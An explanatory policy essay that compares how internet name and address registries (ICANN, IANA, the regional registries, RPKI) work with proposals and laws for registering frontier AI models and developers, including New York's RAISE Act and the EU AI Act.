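# Could internet naming and address registries inform a registry of frontier AI deployments?

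## How internet names and addresses are registered, and the case for copying the system for AI

A device that connects directly to the internet needs a number that no other device is using, called an IP address after the Internet Protocol, the common rules networks use to exchange data. People mostly type domain names instead, which have endings such as .com, .org or .uk. The domain name system (DNS), a directory spread across many computers, turns each name into the corresponding number. If two parties held the same name or number, messages would go to the wrong place. Names and numbers therefore each need a registry, a body that keeps the authoritative record of who holds which identifier. The record itself is also called a registry.

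These registries work across nearly every border, though no treaty created them. Private organisations run most of them under contract, leave much of the customer contact to accredited companies, and can withdraw an entry from a holder who breaks the rules. There were 411.6 million registered domain names at the end of September 2026, 33 million more than a year earlier, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026*, an industry summary sponsored by Verisign, the American company that runs .com.

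No worldwide record of this kind exists for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the leading edge. A registry of these models, of the chips they run on, or of their deployments (the particular settings in which someone uses a model) might copy features of the internet's registries. How much it could copy depends on what makes those registries work.

### A domain name, from purchase to use

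A small charity that wants a name ending in .org buys it from a registrar, a company accredited to sell domain names and enter buyers' details in the registry. The charity then becomes the registrant, the holder of the name. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, accredits registrars. It is a California non-profit that coordinates the top of the system. There are more than two thousand accredited registrars, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). The charity must give its registrar a name, postal address, email address and telephone number. It may also buy through a reseller, such as the firm that hosts its website. ICANN does not accredit resellers, and the registrar remains accountable for what they do.

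The registrar forwards the order to the registry for .org. Every top-level domain, the last part of a name, has its own registry. According to ICANN's *Domain Name Industry*, the registry sets the rules for registering names under its domain, accepts requests from registrars, keeps the database of names, and runs the servers that publish where each name leads.

Contracts follow the same chain. The charity has an agreement with its registrar that sets the fees and the terms of renewal and transfer. The registrar has one agreement with the registry and another with ICANN. The registry also has an agreement with ICANN if its domain is a generic one, such as .com or .org. The charity has no contract with ICANN, so ICANN can impose requirements on registrants only through the registrar's terms. Country-code domains such as .uk work somewhat differently, since buyers generally register through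 the operator of that domain.

The root zone sits above all the registries. It is a single file that lists every top-level domain and the servers that answer for it. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which today is a set of functions inside ICANN's organisation, is responsible for the file's contents. According to IANA's *Root Zone Management*, it assigns a manager to each top-level domain, records the technical details in the root zone and publishes a register of who manages what. Verisign then checks the changes, adds a cryptographic signature that lets others detect tampering and publishes the file at least once a day. Kane, writing for Verisign, reports in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* that ICANN recently renewed this arrangement for eight years.

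Twelve independent organisations serve copies of the file to the rest of the internet under thirteen identities, lettered A to M. Verisign operates two of them, A and J. Each letter stands for a group of machines that share an address, and the network sends each query to the site that is closest according to its routing tables. Make Tech Easier put the total at 2,003 working copies on 11 August 2026.

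The charity's name is now ready for use. ICANN's *Understanding the Internet's Root Server System* (2022) explains how such a name is looked up, using ICANN's own website as the example. A laptop sends the name to a resolver, a computer that performs lookups for many users. The resolver queries a root server, which holds information only about top-level domains and so refers the resolver to the servers for .org. One of those refers it to the server that holds the details of ICANN's own domain. That server sends back the number, 192.0.43.7, and the resolver passes it to the laptop.

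Most lookups don't reach the root, because resolvers store and reuse earlier answers. In their *FAQ*, the root server operators say that typically fewer than 1% of queries need fresh contact with the root, and that resolvers can keep root data for up to two days. A deletion from the root would therefore take effect gradually. The registries also have no part in the traffic itself, because the laptop connects directly to the website once it has the number. ICANN disclaims responsibility for online content, spam, financial transactions and data protection.

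### An address block, from the central pool to a network

Internet addresses are distributed differently from domain names, which people buy through two thousand retailers. Most of the internet still uses the fourth version of the Internet Protocol, IPv4, in which an address is a 32-bit number, allowing about 4.3 billion addresses. IPv6, which networks began to deploy in 1999, has 128-bit addresses and therefore a vastly larger supply.

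IANA manages the central pool of internet addresses. It allocates large blocks to five regional internet registries, which are member organisations: AFRINIC for Africa, APNIC for Asia and the Pacific, ARIN for North America, LACNIC for Latin America, and RIPE NCC for Europe and the Middle East. These borders are approximate; the Caribbean, for instance, is split between ARIN and LACNIC. *Internet Number Resources*, a guide from the NRO, the regional registries' joint body, explains that each region writes its own distribution policies. An internet provider in Nairobi that needs addresses would apply to AFRINIC and show that it meets that registry's current criteria. The provider then assigns addresses from its block to its customers, acting as a local internet registry. IANA almost never deals with providers or end users directly. IANA's *Number Resources* describes an exception for special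 technical purposes such as multicast, which sends one stream of data to many receivers.

The size of an allocation depends on need. Under IANA's *Making Internet Number Resource Allocations to Regional Internet Registries*, a regional registry can ask for more IPv6 space when it has less than half of a /12 left. A /12 is the block of all addresses that share the same first twelve bits. The central supply of IPv4 addresses has run out, according to IANA's *Number Resource Allocation Data*. IANA can now hand out only IPv4 space it has recovered, which it divides among the five regions by formula.

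*The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013), written by engineers, two of them from regional registries, sets out the aims behind these rules. The pool of addresses is finite, so allocations have to match what networks need for their operations. Routers must keep track of where every block is, so it helps to give out addresses in a hierarchy, which lets a provider announce one large block instead of hundreds of small ones. The record must also be accurate, above all so that no two parties hold the same address. Housley and colleagues concede that these aims can conflict with one another and with the interests of particular users.

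They also exclude operational questions from the registry system, such as whether and how the holder of a block announces it to other networks. AFRINIC can record that a block belongs to the provider in Nairobi, but other companies own the routers that send traffic there and configure them as they choose.

### Why names and addresses have separate governance

ICANN is at the top of both systems, but it has much more power over names than over addresses. Its power over names comes from contracts. It accredits registrars, and a company must sign an agreement with it to operate a generic top-level domain. Its relationship with the regional address registries rests on a memorandum of understanding. *Principles for Operation of Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) Registries* (Housley and Kolkman, 2020) assigns oversight of the number registries to those regional bodies, which answer to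 their communities through elected boards. A council elected by those communities coordinates any global address policy, and ICANN's board ratifies the policy after a review of the process.

Under older rules, someone who disliked a regional registry's decision could appeal to IANA as a last resort, but they can't now. Housley and colleagues explain that the regions developed their own appeal procedures, which came to be accepted locally, and that a further appeal to IANA was no longer appropriate. They describe IANA as "a role, not an organization", and for addresses it acts mostly as a wholesaler.

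Part of the explanation is that three of the five regional registries were already running before ICANN existed, so ICANN had no occasion to design the regional system. *RIR Governance Document* (Potter, Lescano and Blumberg, 2026) dates the founding of RIPE NCC to 1992, APNIC to 1993 and ARIN to 1997. LACNIC followed in 2002 and AFRINIC in 2005.

Addresses and names also raise different disputes. One address is about as good as another, so the hard questions are how many a network needs and how to share out a shrinking supply without making routing unmanageable. Domain names are unlikely to run out, but a particular name can be worth a great deal and two firms may both have a claim to it, so decisions about names involve trademark law, resale and competition policy. A membership body of engineers could plausibly settle questions about address allocation, but it is poorly suited to settling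 disputes over names.

The third family of identifiers, which the public never sees, is protocol parameters. These are small constants that software needs to communicate, such as the number that marks a message as belonging to a given protocol. IANA keeps more than two thousand registries of them, overseen by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of the engineering community. Internet registries therefore follow at least three arrangements, with three lines of accountability, and anyone proposing to copy "the ICANN model" would need to specify which part they mean.

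The regional registries themselves need recognition. The criteria ICANN adopted in 2001 for recognizing new ones cover how a regional registry is set up in much more detail than what should happen if one stops doing its job, and AFRINIC's troubles have made that gap pressing. In June 2026, Potter and colleagues, who sit on the council that advises ICANN on address policy, reported on the state of a draft replacement. It would add regular audits, emergency cover by another operator and, after an attempt at rehabilitation, derecognition.

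### From Jon Postel's lists to the end of United States oversight

The system for registering internet names and addresses grew out of a list maintained by Jon Postel, a graduate student at the University of California at Los Angeles. The list recorded the names and addresses of hosts on the ARPANET, the US Defense Department research network from which the internet developed. Postel also kept the list of Requests for Comments, the papers in which the network's engineers wrote down their specifications. He continued this work under contracts with the Defense Department's research agency after moving to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California. "IANA" began as a collective label for these duties. This account comes from *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration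 (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

For years, Postel both published the specifications and ran the registries they relied on. Housley and Kolkman see advantages in keeping the two jobs close together but say this was never required, and separate bodies do them today. The single list of names became a burden to maintain, and in the 1980s engineers replaced it with the DNS, in which each part of the hierarchy keeps its own records.

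On 31 December 1992 the National Science Foundation, which had taken over the funding of the civilian network, signed an agreement with a company named Network Solutions to register domain names. Network Solutions ran .com, .org and .net without competition, on a first come, first served basis. It also maintained the authoritative copy of the root, a task Verisign took over when it later bought the company. Complaints accumulated as businesses came online. NTIA lists the lack of competition, expensive disputes between trademark owners and holders of names, and the growing share of users outside the United States who wanted a say. It also says that once names had commercial value, people with no formal accountability could not go on deciding case by case whether to add new top-level domains.

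Postel tried to fix this himself in May 1996 by proposing up to 50 new registries, each with up to three new top-level domains. Fellow engineers heavily criticized the plan. That September, IANA and the Internet Society, an association of internet professionals, set up a committee, which instead proposed seven new domains, a consortium of competing registrars to sell names in all of them, and compulsory mediation and arbitration of trademark conflicts. Critics objected that engineers had dominated the process and that business had too small a part in it. Meanwhile, a few enterprises, including AlterNIC and name.space, had started to sell names in top-level domains they had invented, which only a fraction of internet users could reach.

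The Clinton administration had by then decided to withdraw in stages from managing internet names and addresses. Its statement of June 1998, which had no legal force, invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation and set out four principles for the system: stability, competition, private bottom-up coordination and representation. IANA made a submission on behalf of the new body, ICANN, on 2 October 1998, according to a letter written later that month by an NTIA official (Burr, 1998). ICANN took over the IANA functions under a contract with the Commerce Department.

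That contract gave one government a special position over a worldwide resource for almost two decades. In 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to gather proposals for a replacement from companies, engineers, civil society, governments and users. The contract expired at the end of September 2016. On 1 October ICANN (2016) announced that a process "underway since 1998" was complete and told users to expect no change online. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, has performed the functions since then, according to IANA (2016).

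The Empowered Community, a mechanism in ICANN's own bylaws, took the place of the United States, and no other government or treaty body did. It represents the groups that take part in ICANN's work. It can reject budgets and bylaws and remove directors, up to the entire board, as John Curran of ARIN explains in a comment beneath CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, an October 2025 essay by the law professor Joanna Kulesza. Kulesza argues that the root still rests on private agreements under Californian law. Both Curran and his critics in that exchange doubt that ICANN's structure makes a good general model.

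### The argument from analogy

An AI registry could list the companies that develop frontier models, the models themselves, their deployments, or the specialised chips they run on. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) is the best-known early proposal. It would require developers to disclose the size, training and known capabilities of large models to a government office in confidence, and would make it illegal for anyone to deploy or use an unregistered one. Its precedents are the registration of companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, all of which rely on state authority.

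The comparison with the internet suggests a more ambitious registry, one that works across borders without a treaty. The argument is that private bodies have kept reliable records of internet names and addresses for decades, relying mainly on contracts and, as their main sanction, withdrawing entries. Frontier AI also crosses borders, so a similar registry could establish who is responsible for an AI system and end its use if the holder broke the terms of registration. This conclusion follows only if AI shares the five features that make the internet registries effective, and each feature serves as a premise.

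1. Dependence: those whom the registry governs depend on it. A shop whose name vanishes from the DNS loses the customers who type that name, because their resolvers follow the record. The operators of those resolvers are relying parties, people who consult a registry before acting and so give its entries their effect. For AI, the relying parties might be cloud companies, app stores or business customers.

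2. Identity: it is possible to say what an entry refers to, and the thing stays the same while the entry stands. A domain name is a string of characters, and any computer can tell whether two strings match. An AI entry would have to refer to something just as definite.

3. Delegated checking: the registry can trust intermediaries to check applicants and their details. ICANN has no dealings with most of the holders of 411.6 million names; registrars collect the information. An AI registry might lean on auditors or cloud providers in the same way.

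4. Effective withdrawal: when the registry removes an entry, the conduct that prompted the removal stops. The general term for removal is revocation, and it can apply to an entry, to an intermediary's accreditation, or to a registry's own recognition.

5. Independence: the registry does not bend to the interests of those it registers, of a litigant, of its own insiders or of a government. The usual word for such bending is capture.

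The conclusion fails if any of the five conditions is missing. If developers don't depend on the registry, they can ignore it without consequence. If an entry doesn't reliably identify the system it covers, a developer can comply with the letter of the entry while running something else. If entries are poorly checked, the registry fills with false information. If withdrawing an entry has no effect, misconduct can be recorded in the registry but not stopped. If the registry isn't independent, the other four conditions make matters worse, because they give whoever has captured it an effective tool.

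A registry meant only to inform a government could work without an effective way to withdraw registrations. Hadfield and colleagues present registration as a first step towards giving governments that information, although they include de-registration among the penalties for deceptive disclosure.

Not every premise has to hold already, because law can supply some of what is missing. A ban on the use of unregistered models, such as Hadfield and colleagues propose, would create by statute the dependence that grew up around the DNS by habit. Technical design might supply other parts, for instance a cryptographic mark that ties a running system to its registry entry. But the more the proposal relies on statutes and new engineering, the less the record of ICANN and the regional registries counts as evidence that an AI registry would work, and the closer the proposal comes to ordinary state licensing.

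## Why operators follow a registry that cannot compel them

People use a coordination registry because their systems can't connect with anyone else's without it, and a compulsory registry because the law requires it. Vehicle registration is compulsory, since an unregistered car drives just as well as a registered one. The first premise, dependence, is much easier to satisfy with a coordination registry, because users who ignore it mostly hurt themselves. A compulsory registry needs inspectors and courts wherever it is meant to apply.

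### One root, by choice

The DNS root is a coordination registry. Whoever runs a resolver decides which root servers it queries. Most operators keep the list of addresses that came with the software, but they can replace it. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) states that every full resolver "delegates" the root to the servers "of its choice".

ICANN can't change those machines itself, so some changes are very slow. Resolvers that check the root's cryptographic signature need a copy of the matching key. According to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), IANA published a new key in July 2024, added it to the root zone in January 2025 and scheduled the switch for October 2026. In May 2026 APNIC was still using indirect measurements to work out how many resolvers had the new key.

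Anyone can also set up a rival root, but the Internet Architecture Board called more than one public root "not technically feasible". It reasoned that a resolver accepts the first answer it receives and can't tell whether another root would have given a different one, so two people clicking the same link could reach different websites. Mueller (2001) replied in *Competing DNS Roots* that alternative roots were already running, on the same software as the official one. He thought the barrier was economic. A name is worth more when more people can reach it, so names in a new root are worth little at first, and few operators have a reason to point their resolvers there.

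Mueller was right about feasibility. The board's warning applies to roots that assign the same ending to different holders, and the alternative roots of the time generally avoided this. They copied ICANN's list and added their own endings. Their users could reach every ordinary name, but everyone else got an error when they tried one of the added names. Mueller cites an estimate that 0.3% of the world's name servers pointed to alternative roots in mid-2000. If the users of those servers were typical, 997 of every 1,000 potential customers could not reach a shop at one of the added names.

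A dispute over .biz showed how much this favoured the incumbent. Leah Gallegos was already running .biz in an alternative root when ICANN awarded the name to a joint venture in November 2000. A few months later she told a congressional hearing that ICANN was driving her out of business. ICANN had broken no technical rule, and almost every resolver used its version of .biz.

This advantage lets ICANN impose rules that have little to do with making names work, such as its procedure for domain name disputes. Mueller notes that if ICANN recognised the endings of other roots, registrants who disliked its rules could register elsewhere and lose nothing. The same kind of power would be useful to an AI registry, but it has limits. Mueller blamed the alternative roots on ICANN's reluctance to add endings. ICANN had charged each applicant a non-refundable $50,000 and approved seven of the nearly 300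 endings that 43 organisations bid for. Interest in alternatives rose when the official process stalled and fell when it looked promising.

Mueller thought a browser maker or a big internet provider could break this pattern by moving millions of users to another root through a default setting, and that a populous country could do the same by regulation. Chew (2022), in *OCTO-34 Challenges with Alternative Name Systems*, a message to an ICANN mailing list, notes that the browsers Opera, Brave and Beacon each open one set of alternative names by default. She guessed that ICANN's technical staff considered these browsers marginal and would think differently if Chrome, Firefox or Edge followed.

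### Scarce addresses and the market in them

Address registries also coordinate, since each address must have a single holder. Networks used to have a second reason to follow them, because the registries were the only source of new addresses, but that reason has largely disappeared for IPv4. According to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), about 3.69 billion IPv4 addresses were allocated at the end of 2025 and only 3.9 million were available, nearly all of them at APNIC and AFRINIC.

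A network that needs more IPv4 addresses now usually buys or leases them from another holder, and the registry updates its record after a sale. APNIC counts 5,619 registered transfers in 2025, covering 33.4 million addresses. Another 29.7 million moved in the first half of 2026, according to Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026).

The price of an IPv4 address rose from just under $10 before 2016 to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021, then fell to an average of about $22 by January 2026. In CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026), the broker IPv4.Global says its own sales averaged about $14 an address for blocks of 65,536 or more and $24.20 for blocks of 256 to 1,024. At those rates, a block of 256 costs about $6,200 and a block of 65,536 about $917,000. SIDN's *IPv4 address block prices continue to fall* reports that lenders still seem willing to accept address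 blocks as collateral.

Because networks can now buy addresses on the market, they rely on a registry less for supply and more for proof of who holds which addresses. A buyer who has paid $917,000 for addresses will want the registry to record the purchase. Networks can also get by with fewer addresses than before, because address translation lets many devices share one public address. By APNIC's figures, it allows some 30 billion devices to use about 3 billion addresses.

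Some of the market may bypass the registries. A registered transfer has to comply with the registry's policies, and APNIC suspects that some parties avoid this by leasing addresses or keeping a deal confidential, though it can't tell how many. Only about 7% of the blocks that moved to a different network during 2025 appear in the transfer logs, but blocks move for many reasons besides a sale.

A registry can also try to stop its members from leaving. In February 2026, AFRINIC ratified a policy that bars holders from transferring AFRINIC-issued addresses out of its region. Lu's *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC* quotes the policy and AFRINIC's staff assessment, which noted that the registry would therefore not lose members to other registries through such transfers. Lu heads an address business and is in dispute with AFRINIC, but the quotations come from the registry's own documents.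 Members who can't take their addresses elsewhere have less bargaining power over fees and rules.

### How route certification works

For most of the internet's history, the address registries had no technical influence over where traffic went. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which address blocks they can reach, and a router cannot check these announcements on its own. A network that announces someone else's block, by mistake or on purpose, can therefore attract traffic meant for the real holder.

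Route certification, known as RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure), lets networks check announcements against signed statements that trace back to the registries. It works in four steps:

1. The registry gives the holder of a block a certificate.
2. The holder uses it to sign a route origin authorisation, a statement of which network may announce the block and how finely that network may divide it.
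3. Other networks download these statements and verify the signatures.
4. Their routers compare each incoming announcement with the statements. An announcement is valid if it matches one, invalid if it contradicts one, and "not found" if no statement covers the block.

*A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) calls the software that does the checking "Relying Party" software. The network's operator then decides what to do with the result. Operators that filter generally reject invalid announcements but still accept those marked "not found".

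Signing is much more common among address holders than filtering is among network operators. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% were not found and 2.0% were invalid. By 29 June, signed statements covered 67.43% of announced blocks, according to a count by the network operator Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Yet only 26.6% of the vantage points in APNIC's February figures showed filtering. APNIC explains that signing has clear benefits and little risk, whereas operators who filter may accidentally cut off legitimate traffic.

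Filtering still has a large effect, because many of the biggest networks do it. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. Signing can also spread quickly when a few organisations control most of the addresses. Kentik found that coverage in China rose from 4% to 81% in a few months of 2026, after the national registry began publishing statements for the major providers.

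RPKI makes networks depend more on their registries and on accurate entries. Kentik describes a national outage in North Korea caused by a mistake in the country's first RPKI statements, which were meant to cover its four blocks of 256 addresses. Most holders also leave the technical work to the registry. Of the 8,403 organisations that had signed up for ARIN's certification services by early 2026, 98% used the version that ARIN hosts. Housley and colleagues put routing outside the registry system, but the registries now run a service that affects it.

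The dependence is incomplete, however. If a holder's statement disappears and no other statement covers the address block, the block's routes usually become "not found", and most networks still carry them. Operators could hardly reject all such routes while about a third of routes have no statement. RPKI also verifies only the network where a route starts. Newer records that help check the rest of the path cover about 0.5% of networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

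An AI registry would face the same problem with unlisted models. Relying parties could easily reject a model that contradicted its entry, such as one that claimed to be a registered model but failed a check. But they could not reject all unlisted models until most legitimate developers had registered, and developers would have less reason to register before then.

### An unregistered model still runs

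The most direct objection to the analogy is that AI has no equivalent of the DNS root. Chris McElroy asks about this in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, and Mark Datysgeld replies in the comments that the DNS had a "unique technical chokepoint" because everyone needed to use the same root. Language models need no common root. A person can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, modify it and run it on a consumer graphics card, and it works equally well whether or not it is registered.

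In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Stanford researcher Charles Mok argues that internet governance worked partly because names and addresses have to be unique, and because people wanted a single internet. Mok doubts that anyone sane wants "one world, one AI", and says that most governments and users would like more models to choose from and that many countries want their own.

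Datysgeld and Mok are right that the models themselves create no dependence. A simple inequality shows what would have to replace it. An operator who cares only about money will register when

B + pF > C

In a pure coordination registry, the benefit of being listed is enough by itself to exceed the cost of registering, which includes fees, staff time, disclosure and any restrictions that come with the entry. A compulsory registry relies on the expected penalty for staying unregistered, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty.

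The annual figures below are invented to show how the inequality works.

| Operator | B | p | F | C | B + pF | Registers? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Small internet provider | $1,000,000 | 0% | $0 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| AI developer, weak enforcement | $100,000 | 10% | $5,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $600,000 | No |
| AI developer, strong enforcement | $100,000 | 50% | $5,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,600,000 | Yes |
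| AI developer whose customers insist on listing | $3,100,000 | 0% | $0 | $2,000,000 | $3,100,000 | Yes |
| Fraudster with a downloaded model | −$50,000 | 1% | $5,000,000 | $20,000 | $0 | No |

The internet provider would register even if the cost rose fiftyfold, because it could not operate without unique addresses. The AI developer gains little from being listed beyond some goodwill, so with a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty for not registering would have to exceed $19 million before registration was worth the cost. Hadfield and colleagues' proposed ban on unregistered models works mainly by raising the expected penalty (the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty), as do the statutory duties that some governments have adopted.

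Violations are also harder to detect with AI than with internet addresses. A network that misuses an address block has to announce the block to other networks, so outsiders can see what it is doing, but a model can run on a private computer without anyone else knowing.

Customers who buy only listed models could give developers much of the incentive to register that penalties would otherwise have to provide. In the fourth case, these customers account for $3 million of the developer's annual profit. If only some of them checked whether a model was listed, the benefit of registering would shrink in proportion. Without penalties, the developer would register only if customers accounting for about 63% of that profit checked. With the weak enforcement of the second case, 47% would be enough.

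Neither approach works on fraudsters, for whom a public entry is a liability. A voluntary registry would therefore tend to attract the developers with the least to hide. It could still help customers choose among them, but it would reveal little about what the most dangerous operators were doing.

### Ways to create dependence

Datysgeld expects governments to use the chokepoints they can reach, and lists computing supply, mainstream distribution platforms, procurement and compliance rules. No worldwide frontier AI registry exists yet, so working examples of anyone insisting on registration come from other fields.

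Public procurement is probably the easiest place to start, since a government can set conditions on its own purchases without waiting for other buyers. The United States already does this for cloud computing through FedRAMP, a programme that assesses and lists services for federal agencies. A similar condition for AI would immediately raise B for any developer that wanted government business. It could also favour large companies. McElroy, a former small contractor, recalls that Philadelphia opened a housing programme to all bidders but made the winners wait a year for payment, which small firms couldn't afford.

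Cloud companies could require a registry entry before they rent out enough computing power to run a frontier model. Hosting companies in mainland China similarly ask for a government filing number before they put a website online. The state requires them to do this, so the example shows that intermediaries can enforce registration but is little evidence that they would do so voluntarily. A cloud company that imposed the requirement alone would risk losing customers to a competitor. The requirement would also not cover developers that own their data centres or anyone whose model can run on a desktop computer.

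App stores similarly sit between developers and users. Apple and Google already require developers to enrol before distributing apps through their stores, and could ask for a model's registry entry at the same time. But as Mok notes, people also reach language models through a browser, and app stores have no control over that route.

It has long been common for ship insurers to require a certificate from a recognised classification society. The certificate is useful to insurers because the society has inspected the ship against technical standards. An AI registry that recorded only a developer's name and address would give insurers much less reason to offer registered developers better terms, or to refuse cover to developers that stayed out.

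The closest thing to a new root would be software that rejects unlisted counterparts. Since 2018, for example, Google's Chrome has rejected newly issued public website certificates unless they appear in public logs. Certificate companies complied because their customers' sites would otherwise have shown errors to a large share of the web's users. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, could apply a similar rule before exchanging data or money with one another. Developers are already building directories for agents. If the most widely used agents accepted only listed counterparts, a new agent would need an entry to deal with them, just as a shop needs a name in the ordinary DNS for customers to reach its website.

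That would give a registry influence over agents that deal with strangers. If a company runs a frontier model on its own hardware for its own staff, no outside customer, host or counterpart could insist that it register. B then stays close to zero, and registration depends on a legal duty and on someone being able to detect violations.

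## Duties to register frontier AI that are already in law

Several governments have already created legal duties to register frontier AI or notify authorities about it. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers must file a statement with New York State before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The European Union requires developers to notify it of their most capable models, and China requires a filing before a chatbot opens to the public.

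### Registration, disclosure, licensing and auditing

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay on American proposals, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compare registration with disclosure, licensing and auditing. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish facts about a model so that customers can make up their own minds. A registration rule requires the developer to send such facts to a government agency, but lets it release the model without waiting for approval. A licensing rule bars release until an agency has reviewed and approved the model. An audit is an examination of the model or the company by officials or an outside firm, and can accompany any of these rules.

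By this test, the charity that bought a .org name only registered it. A company that wants to run a new top-level domain needs something closer to a licence, because ICANN decides whether to sign an agreement with it. Laws don't always use these terms this way. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the process is a form of licensing because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it accepts a product. A register that the public can read is also a form of disclosure.

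Guha and colleagues think registration is best at filling gaps in what regulators know. They doubt that an agency could easily run an AI register. The first difficulty is deciding which models belong on it. Researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and a model that falls below the threshold at release may cross it later, when someone trains it further or connects it to other software. Size and training computation are easier to measure, but they become poor guides to capability as small models improve. Companies also design products around thresholds. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just under the limit.

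An agency must also check what developers tell it, which may require a full audit. Clinical trials are a discouraging precedent. American sponsors must enter trial results in a federal database, but Guha and colleagues cite a study that found almost 55% of sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Late reporting could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. Hedge funds are a better precedent, because misreporting fell after registration requirements took effect.

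Guha and colleagues also warn that even a small fraction of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, could overwhelm an agency. The site already held more than 120,000 when they wrote. This is a strong objection to registering AI in general, but it has little force if only the few companies that train frontier models must register. Their concern about independent researchers is harder to answer. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from researchers and open-source developers, so a register that burdened them could leave the government knowing less than before.

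A register would help regulators by giving each system a name. Without a register, an official who receives three incident reports may be unable to tell whether they concern the same model, or whether that model is still in use.

### What the proposals would record

Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 to set the registration threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They suggested that the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could host the first registry. Developers would not have to hand over the models or the training data themselves. The ban on unregistered models would also apply to buyers, who could ask a developer for evidence of registration.

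McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked this out in more detail, with Hadfield as a co-author. Before a public release, a developer would report:

- basic information about the organisation, and whether the model is open-source
- the model's functions, its size in parameters and an outline of its architecture
- the hardware, and the computation used in training and any later retraining
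- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security standards that protect the model's key components
- the tests the developer ran, how it ran them and what they showed
- how it monitors the model after release

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. They could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members. The registry would set no safety standards, because McKernon and colleagues think AI testing methods are still too immature to support them. Their proposal would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, and secondarily by fining developers a percentage of annual turnover.

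This design borrows little from ICANN. National governments would run the registries themselves and outsource as little as possible, so there would be no equivalent of registrars. A registration in one country would have effect in another only if the two recognised each other's registrations or countries eventually adopted a single registry.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, relies more on buyers to enforce registration. Employers face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may legally work in the country, and she would similarly penalize commercial buyers of AI who don't check that a model is registered. Foreign developers would then have to register in order to sell. If a serious danger came to light, the government could use what she calls an "off-switch": it would suspend the model's registration, and buyers would have to stop using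 it.

For this to work quickly, a buyer's software might have to check the model's status every time it sent a request. Unlike a DNS lookup, this check could be skipped and the request would still go through, so the law would have to penalize skipping it. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should cover a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal work. She also proposes a separate register for AI agents, so that people who deal with one can find out whom to sue.

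Hadfield found it striking that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI. New York enacted one in March 2026, but its register will hold much less than any of these proposals call for.

### The laws compared

| Law | What it lists | Can the public read it? | Consequence of staying off |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law section 1428, from January 2027 | Companies | Yes, the names of those that have filed | $1,000 a day and unpaid fees, plus penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
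| California, SB 53, since January 2026 | Nothing; the state receives reports | No | None, but up to $1 million for failing to report |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Models | The Commission must publish the list, without trade secrets | The Commission can add the model itself, and can fine the developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk database | AI systems in sensitive fields, and their use by public bodies | Mostly; entries on policing, migration and borders are closed | Fines, once the main duties apply in December 2027 |
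| China, generative AI filing | Services open to the public | Yes | No lawful launch; officials can suspend the service |

### New York's register of companies

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and amended it heavily in March 2026. Its duty to register, in section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law (*Large frontier developer disclosure*), applies to companies that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

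Such a company must submit a statement with its name and all its trading names, its main address and the address of every office in the state, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only name holders of 50% or more, so it would name nobody if no one holds that much. The company must renew the statement after two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or there is a material change in the reported information.

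None of these fields describes a developer's frontier models or records how many it has. That information appears in transparency reports, which developers publish on their own websites when they release a model. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm DWT, the reports cover the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

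Section 1428 lets the state office that runs the register decide what information the statement must contain. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). With these powers, the office could probably expand the register from a list of companies to a list of models without new legislation.

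That office, part of the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law and said hiring was underway, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's public records law doesn't cover those reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

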